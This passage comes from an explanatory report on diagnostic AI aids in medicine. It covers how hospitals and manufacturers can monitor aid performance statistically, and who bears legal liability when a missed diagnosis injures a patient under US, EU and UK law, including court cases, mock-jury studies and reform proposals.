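| How often staff follow wrong advice, override the aid or leave alerts unanswered | Unsafe reliance, or more alerts than staff can handle | Clinical leaders; whoever manages the workflow | Change the alerts, clarify roles, test again |
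| Tests, referrals and waiting times | Demand beyond capacity, or delays for one group | The clinical service; operations and safety staff | Change the threshold, add capacity |
| Injuries and near misses per use | One very serious event, or a repeated one | Safety committee; system's owner; developer | Contain the problem, report it, correct or withdraw the aid |

Neither these checks nor the five-stage scheme has been tested. The checks also leave each hospital to set the exact limits, which is difficult when it has few patients.

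Suppose a small hospital sees 20 patients with the disease each quarter, and its diagnostic aid has a sensitivity of 90%, so it misses two of them on average. If the hospital suspends the aid whenever it misses three or more, chance alone will cause a suspension in 32% of quarters, so about four years in five will include at least one. If the hospital waits for five misses, false suspensions drop to 4% of quarters. But if the sensitivity then falls to 75%, the hospital has only a 59% chance of noticing the drop in any one quarter.

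Some warning signs appear sooner because they don't depend on a confirmed diagnosis. If an aid normally flags 10% of 2,000 patients a month, the monthly count should fall between about 174 and 226 in 19 months out of 20. A jump to 300 would be obvious within weeks. The cause might be a faulty update, a new scanner or a flu epidemic, so the jump is a reason to investigate but does not by itself justify suspending the aid. The count also would not reveal that a model was flagging the usual number of patients but the wrong ones.

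### Who should do the monitoring

Manufacturers and hospitals each have reasons to want the other to monitor AI-enabled devices after sale. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on how to measure the performance of these devices in actual use, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports. Who does the monitoring will matter more if the agency accepts weaker evidence before sale in return for monitoring afterwards, because whoever monitors would then bear the cost of finding errors.

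The case for making manufacturers responsible for monitoring diagnostic aids is that they built the model, profit from it, know when they have changed it and can compare its performance across many sites. Most small clinics have no data scientist. Richer hospitals test their models more often than poorer ones, so relying on hospitals would mean the least monitoring where patients have the fewest other safeguards.

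Manufacturers can answer that they seldom learn a patient's final diagnosis, since that would require access to confidential records. They also do not control the scanner, the threshold or the number of staff available to respond to alerts. Epic made a similar argument in reply to the Michigan study of its sepsis model.

Pooling data would solve part of the problem. Ten hospitals like the one above would together see 200 patients with the disease each quarter. If their manufacturer investigated whenever the aid missed 28 or more, it would have a false alarm in about 4% of quarters, as the single hospital did, but would almost certainly notice if sensitivity fell to 75% everywhere, as it might after a bad update. A fault at one hospital, perhaps from a new scanner, would add only about three misses to the expected 20, so the manufacturer would probably overlook it and the hospital would have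 to find it itself.

The AI Act divides the work similarly. Once its duties apply, manufacturers must have a system for monitoring the devices they sell, and the organisations that use them must watch how they operate and report serious risks. Until then, a clinic can write this division into its purchase contract. It could require the manufacturer to notify it of every update, give it access to the aid's past outputs and warn it promptly of faults found at other sites. In return, the clinic could agree to send the manufacturer the final diagnoses for a sample of patients.

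## Who pays when a patient is injured

Even a well-monitored diagnostic aid will contribute to some injuries. An injured patient may need years of care and lose most of their income. In most countries, they can recover these losses only by proving that a particular person or company is legally responsible, and showing that the aid gave a wrong answer is seldom enough.

### What a patient must prove

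A patient can sue the clinician, the hospital or the company that developed the aid.

A patient who sues a clinician usually claims negligence. In both the United States and Germany, the patient must prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The duty is rarely in dispute. A breach means care below what a reasonably competent clinician would have given in the same circumstances, so a wrong diagnosis is not negligent in itself. US juries decide whether there was a breach after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

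A hospital must pay for negligence that its employees commit at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong (vicarious liability). It can also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it buys a diagnostic aid without checking that the aid works with its scanners, or ignores a manufacturer's warning.

In a product liability claim, the patient must show that the aid was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Most US states also require proof that a reasonable, safer design was possible and that the injury was foreseeable, according to Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024).

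### One missed brain bleed

Suppose a woman hits her head and has a CT scan at a small hospital. The diagnostic aid does not flag the scan, the radiologist sees no bleed either, and a doctor sends her home. Two days later she returns with permanent brain damage. When the staff look at the first scan again, they find a thin layer of blood.

Her claim against the radiologist depends on how hard the bleed was to see. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist who missed it. The paper calls this hindsight bias. The radiologist's lawyers can ask other radiologists to read the scan without knowing what happened. If most of them also miss the bleed, her claim is weak.

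She must then prove that the delay caused the damage. Suppose 40% of patients with such a bleed recover if surgeons operate at once, and 10% recover if they operate two days later. Of 100 patients treated late, 90 have lasting damage, and prompt surgery would have spared 30 of them. The chance that the delay caused her damage is therefore 30 in 90, or 33%. Courts usually require more than 50%, so she could lose even if the radiologist was plainly careless. If prompt surgery worked for 80% of patients, the chance would be 70 in 90, or 78%, and she would probably win on this point. Some US states allow a claim for the lost chance of recovery.

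If the radiologist was negligent and works for the hospital, the hospital has to pay. Many US radiologists work for separate companies, but courts often still hold the hospital responsible if the patient reasonably believed the radiologist was on its staff. If the radiologist was not negligent, the patient needs to show that the hospital was. She could argue that it should have tested the aid on its own scans, but she would have to prove that a test would have exposed the weakness and that the hospital would then have made a change that caught her bleed. If the aid had found the bleed in 18 of 20 old scans, the result would have given the hospital no reason to reject it. The hospital could also point out that in the 2023 survey of US hospitals, 39% of those with predictive models had not tested their accuracy locally, although a court can still decide that the common practice is careless.

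The developer can point out that, as with recalls, one miss does not prove a defect if the aid finds as many bleeds as promised. The patient might have a case if the aid did much worse on her hospital's type of scanner and the developer could have corrected this. To show that, her experts would need the model, its test results and a record of which version was running. She would also have to prove that an alarm would have changed the radiologist's report, and clinicians sometimes dismiss correct alarms.

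| Claim against | What she must prove | Where the claim can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, and prompt treatment would probably have prevented the damage | The bleed was subtle, or the damage was likely anyway |
| Hospital, as employer | The radiologist was negligent and the hospital is responsible for the radiologist | The radiologist was careful, or worked for another company |
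| Hospital, for its own conduct | A reasonable hospital would have tested or set up the aid differently, and this would have caught the bleed | Other hospitals do no more, or a local test would have shown nothing |
| Developer | The aid had a defect, a safer design was possible, and the defect caused the damage | The aid performs as advertised, her experts cannot examine it, or the radiologist would have dismissed an alarm |

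If the aid flagged the bleed and the radiologist dismissed the alarm, the injured patient has a stronger claim against the radiologist than if the aid had missed it. The patient has almost no claim against the developer, because the aid worked.

All of these claims can fail when no one has behaved badly. For example, a careful radiologist and a well-designed aid can both miss a faint bleed. In the United States, the patient's health insurance may cover much of her treatment, but she must cover the rest, her lost earnings, and any long-term care that neither insurance nor public benefits pay for. Relatives often provide that care unpaid.

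An injured patient may also never get to court. US injury lawyers typically take a share of the award and pay the experts in advance, so they have reason to decline a case if proving a software defect would cost more than the likely return. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and medicine at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) that a poor model nobody can explain may attract fewer lawsuits than a better model that is easy to understand, because lawyers will struggle to prove that the poor one caused the harm. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* also says that opacity makes causation harder to prove. A developer whose product is harder to examine could therefore pay less, even if the product injures more people.

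### What courts have decided

Neel Guha and Mello reviewed 803 US court cases for the Stanford brief and found 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside health care. The claims fell into three groups: defects in software that manages care or resources, doctors' use of software in decisions about patients, and malfunctions of software inside medical devices. The brief does not count injuries or estimate how often patients win. Court decisions also leave out most malpractice cases, which Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes are settled out of court and out of the public record.

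Stanford HAI describes two obstacles specific to product claims. Courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it is not a tangible object. Federal law also blocks state injury claims about certain FDA-reviewed devices, a rule called pre-emption. Pre-emption probably matters less for diagnostic aids than this suggests, because it mainly protects devices with premarket approval, which only three of the 691 AI-enabled devices described earlier had. The US Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance does not generally give the same protection.

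The best-known case about screening software is from Alabama. In 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic run by Isaac Health because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic licensed a screening programme of up to 31 tests from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff measured Sampson's heart by ultrasound and sent the measurements to HeartWise, which entered them into its software. The software's report classed the results as normal, but no doctor had looked at the images. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner in effect told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later from an inherited heart condition, and his widow, Alicia Sampson, sued the clinic, its two doctors and HeartWise.

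In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.*, a trial judge ruled for all the defendants without a trial. The state's supreme court reversed part of that ruling in May 2023, in a judgment available on Justia.

| Claim | Supreme court's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Failed | The licence left diagnosis to the clinic, and the widow neither alleged nor proved an error in the software or the data entry |
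| Fraud by HeartWise | Could continue | A jury could find that Sampson had relied on claims on the company's website |
| Fraud by the clinic | Failed | He had already made the appointment when he saw the material in the waiting room |
| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Could continue | They had never asked the trial judge to dismiss this claim |

The developer escaped liability partly because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, and partly because there was a lack of evidence against the software. News reports have simplified this outcome, and *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives only the first reason. The widow's own cardiology expert told the court that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He said he was not criticising HeartWise. The court accepted that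 a material mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and that the company was responsible for accurate protocols. A patient who could prove that the software was wrong might therefore succeed where the widow failed.

The judgment decided only which claims could go ahead, so it did not establish that anybody was negligent or had committed fraud. It is also unclear whether its reasoning would apply to trained models, because HeartWise's software compared measurements with set protocols. Even if a claim had succeeded, the damages might not have matched the family's losses, because Alabama allows only punitive damages for a wrongful death, and these depend on how badly the defendant behaved.

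More recent rulings come from outside diagnosis. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let contract claims continue against the insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm it had allegedly used to end payments for nursing care. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims continue against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, which weakens the argument that software is too intangible to be one. But this was a trial court's ruling early in the case, and other courts do not have to follow it. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Experts still see few established precedents for radiology.

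More cases will probably follow. Berlin found that the first lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois, came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

### Contracts that shift the cost

Who pays can depend as much on the hospital's contract with the developer as on the verdict. Under an indemnification clause, the hospital promises to repay the developer for patients' claims. If a court awards a patient $2 million and finds the developer 60% responsible and the hospital 40%, the developer would ordinarily pay $1.2 million and the hospital $0.8 million, but under the clause the hospital repays the developer's share and so bears the full $2 million.

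A cap on liability has a similar effect. If the hospital has paid the patient the full $2 million and tries to recover $1.2 million from the developer, a clause limiting the developer's liability to one year's fee of $50,000 leaves the hospital with $1.95 million of the cost. Developers also use disclaimers stating that clinicians must check every output and remain responsible for the diagnosis.

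The contract does not normally remove the patient's right to sue the developer, because the patient did not sign it. In Sampson, however, the court used the licence to decide which tasks were HeartWise's responsibility, so contract wording can affect a patient's claim indirectly. The patient may also have trouble collecting the award if a small clinic has taken on the developer's share in the contract and its insurance does not cover the total.

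Mello advises hospitals to negotiate these terms. She argued in 2024 that they had strong bargaining power because many companies wanted to sell to them, often in exchange for patient data. A large hospital group is more likely to have that power than a clinic with a few hundred patients, which may have to accept a standard contract or do without the aid. Even a small clinic can follow her advice to record the exact version it uses. Without that record, the clinic and the patient may be unable to show what went wrong.

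### How mock jurors assign blame

Because there are so few verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with two lawsuits against radiologists (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Participants read one of five versions, which differed only in the information given about the AI.

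| Version of the brain-bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the fifth version, the AI had flagged the abnormality and jurors learned how often its alarms are wrong. Knowing the error rate made them more sympathetic to a radiologist who had dismissed the alarm. In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

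Support for the defence was therefore about 17 percentage points lower when the radiologist had dismissed an AI's alarm than when no AI was used, but only about six points higher when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist. If each participant read one case and the groups were equal, about 130 people read each version. Chance could easily explain a difference of six points in groups of that size, but not one of 17.

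Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right until they hear about its errors, which fits the result for dismissed alarms. When the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, people may instead have taken the AI's low rate of wrong all-clears as a sign that the bleed was hard to find.

The error rate that a jury hears can depend heavily on where it was measured. In the earlier example, 92% of an aid's alarms were false in a screening programme but only 31% in a specialist clinic. A radiologist who dismissed an alarm would want the jury to hear the 92% figure, while the patient's lawyer would prefer the 31%. The fair choice is the rate among patients like the one who was injured, which a hospital can calculate only if it has recorded its own alarms.

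Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result would protect radiologists. Penn State reports that 282 mock jurors read a version of the brain-bleed case in which the AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist still found no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only after the AI's alarm, nearly 75% of the jurors found a failure in the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it both before and after, 53% did. With groups of this size, the true difference could be about 11 to 33 percentage points. The patient's injury was the same in both versions.

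A second reading takes time, which is scarce in hospitals that buy these aids to reduce workload. AJMC (2026) points out that it is unclear whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI also missed the abnormality.

The easiest way for the radiologist to guard against a lawsuit may be to order another test after every alarm. In the screening example, 99 of the 108 patients with alarms would then have an unnecessary test. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that patients would suffer anxiety and discomfort, and everyone would pay more for health care.

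Older experiments examined advice about treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested a concern among legal scholars that doctors would risk liability if they followed unusual AI advice. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. All participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on the dose of chemotherapy, then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

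| AI's advice and doctor's decision | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. They rated accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice similarly, so following the AI did not appear to be the greater legal risk. The evidence for this is weaker among the German physicians, whose results are compatible with a difference of up to 0.67 points in favour of accepting nonstandard advice, almost as large as the 0.72-point difference in favour of accepting standard advice. Their opinions matter because physicians like them advise German courts. The researchers also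 excluded nearly half of the US participants, mostly for unfinished surveys and failed attention checks.

Average ratings were above the midpoint in every condition, so these participants did not generally regard rejection as unreasonable. Bernstein's mock jurors were much harsher, perhaps because people see a missed bleed as a plain mistake but a choice of dose as a matter of judgement. Neither experiment reproduced a real trial, in which jurors hear days of testimony and have to agree on a verdict.

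Bettelheim cites work by Johns Hopkins researchers in which participants consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to a belief that the human operator controls how the technology works in practice.

### The new rules in the European Union

EU law will soon make claims against developers easier. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the hospital installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

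A patient still has to prove an injury, a defect and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding whether a diagnostic aid is defective can consider how the aid continues to learn after sale. Developers remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control or by their failure to supply a safety update.

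The directive helps patients most by making it easier to prove their case. If a patient makes a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a patient who shows that it is likely can also benefit from a presumption. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

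The disclosure rules would give the woman with the brain bleed and her experts a better chance of finding out whether the aid did badly on her type of scanner. A miss would not always count as a defect, because an aid that performs as promised may still be as safe as people can expect. The developer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has excluded this defence.

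An aid that a hospital put into service before the deadline generally stays under the 1985 directive, although a later substantial modification may bring it under the new one. The AI Act's accuracy and data requirements for medical devices do not apply until August 2028. Until then, a patient cannot rely on a breach of those requirements to have the aid presumed defective, but can rely on a breach of existing device law.

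Under the directive, a contract cannot remove the developer's liability to the injured person. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can instead sue the importer or the developer's representative in the EU. The patient usually has three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

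Claims against doctors and hospitals still depend on each country's law. In Romania, for example, a patient must show harm, fault and a clear causal link, according to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help patients prove fault where AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The United Kingdom

The new directive does not apply in Great Britain. Patients injured in NHS hospitals usually claim against the NHS trust, which is responsible for its staff and belongs to a state scheme that pays successful claims. They therefore seldom have to worry about whether the defendant can pay, but they still have to prove negligence. A doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way, provided that their view withstands logical analysis.

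The rule on causation is strict. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a cancer diagnosis and reduced the patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The UK's highest court rejected the claim because the patient would probably not have survived long-term even with a prompt diagnosis. A claim over the same delay would fail for the same reason if a diagnostic aid had contributed to it.

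A claim against the developer falls under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, under which the patient does not have to prove carelessness, but the Act defines a product as goods or electricity. Software inside a scanner is part of a physical product, but it is uncertain whether the Act covers an aid that the hospital downloads or uses online. The Law Commission of England and Wales has been reviewing the Act partly because of such questions. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, notes that courts have so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

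The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warns that doctors and the NHS could be held liable when AI tools make errors, according to OECD's *UK Doctors and NHS Face Legal Risks Over AI Errors in Healthcare*. The society has an interest in reducing its members' liability, but the law largely supports this warning.

### Proposals for reform

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to move some of the cost away from doctors. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health organisations. In the framework, the AMA also opposes contract clauses that protect vendors (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). It argues that doctors cannot be the last barrier against errors when others control how an aid is built and installed (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems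 join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Developers and vendors would be responsible instead, as would hospitals or insurers that require physicians to use a particular product. The AMA also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

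The case for shielding doctors from liability is strongest when they cannot detect the error. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot check. The case is much weaker when the radiologist can examine the scan. Many aids come with instructions to check every output, so a developer could also argue that a doctor who followed a wrong suggestion without checking it had not used the product as intended.

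A liability shield may also do little about the penalty that Bernstein measured. When a radiologist dismisses a correct alarm, the AI product has not caused the injury, so a law covering injuries caused by AI products would probably not protect the radiologist. Stating the AI's error rate in court might help more.

At present, an injured patient's most practical claim is usually against the doctor or the doctor's employer. Patients bear the main risk if a legislature removes that claim without making it easier to sue developers, because some who would now receive compensation will get nothing. Better disclosure would help, but a US patient would still have to prove a defect.

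Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should monitor how the systems perform, because they find it hard to detect flaws in an opaque model themselves. They also have reason to want this because they currently bear much of the risk. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that health care providers are the liable party in most US states. He describes a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for systems that act more independently.

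Device makers oppose some of the extra duties. Their trade association, AdvaMed, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that do not reflect a product's risk. This position on regulation does not address who should compensate patients. On that question, developers can repeat their argument that hospitals control how staff use an aid, and add that developers should not pay for other people's mistakes.

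Compulsory insurance would ensure that a developer can pay. This matters most for start-ups, which may have closed by the time a missed cancer is discovered. It would not help a patient prove the claim. Insurers also have few past cases on which to base premiums, which could be too high for small companies or too low to cover a serious fault in a popular product. Some companies already buy insurance voluntarily. Tanner reports that Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has malpractice insurance.

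Utah is also considering shared liability, according to Anderson. The AMA's principle is that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to understand a risk and prevent harm. This would make the developer responsible for a weakness that it concealed, the hospital for a badly chosen threshold and the radiologist for ignoring an obvious bleed. But the patient may not know which of these happened. The amount the patient receives can also depend on how the law divides the payment. Suppose a court awards $1 million and finds a bankrupt developer 60% responsible and the hospital 40%. If each defendant owes only its own share, the patient gets $400,000. If each is liable for the full amount, the hospital must pay $1 million and absorb the developer's share. The second rule is better for the patient but could discourage small hospitals from using an aid.

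A more radical proposal would let companies provide care themselves. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group, under which states would license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI. A patient who relied on the service would have a provider–patient relationship with the company, which should make it easier to establish that the company owed a duty of care. But the bill gives states weak control over who gets a licence. If a state does not decide within 90 days, the company automatically receives a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Idaho and Iowa did not pass earlier versions of the bill, and the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* rejects licensing AI as a physician.

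No-fault funds compensate injured patients without deciding who was careless. New Zealand covers many treatment injuries this way and generally bars patients from suing for the same loss. The US has a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. A fee on each use could finance a similar fund for diagnostic aids. If clinicians used aids on ten million scans a year and 100 patients received an average of $500,000 each, the fund would need $50 million a year, or $5 a scan, plus administrative costs.

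The fund would still have to decide which injuries an aid had caused. The woman with the faint bleed might qualify, while a patient whose radiologist missed an identical bleed without AI would not. Covering all missed diagnoses would treat the two patients equally but cost far more. A flat charge would also give developers no financial reason to make their aids safer. The fund could charge more for aids that led to more claims per use, but it would need to know how often clinicians used each aid, which public incident reports do not record.
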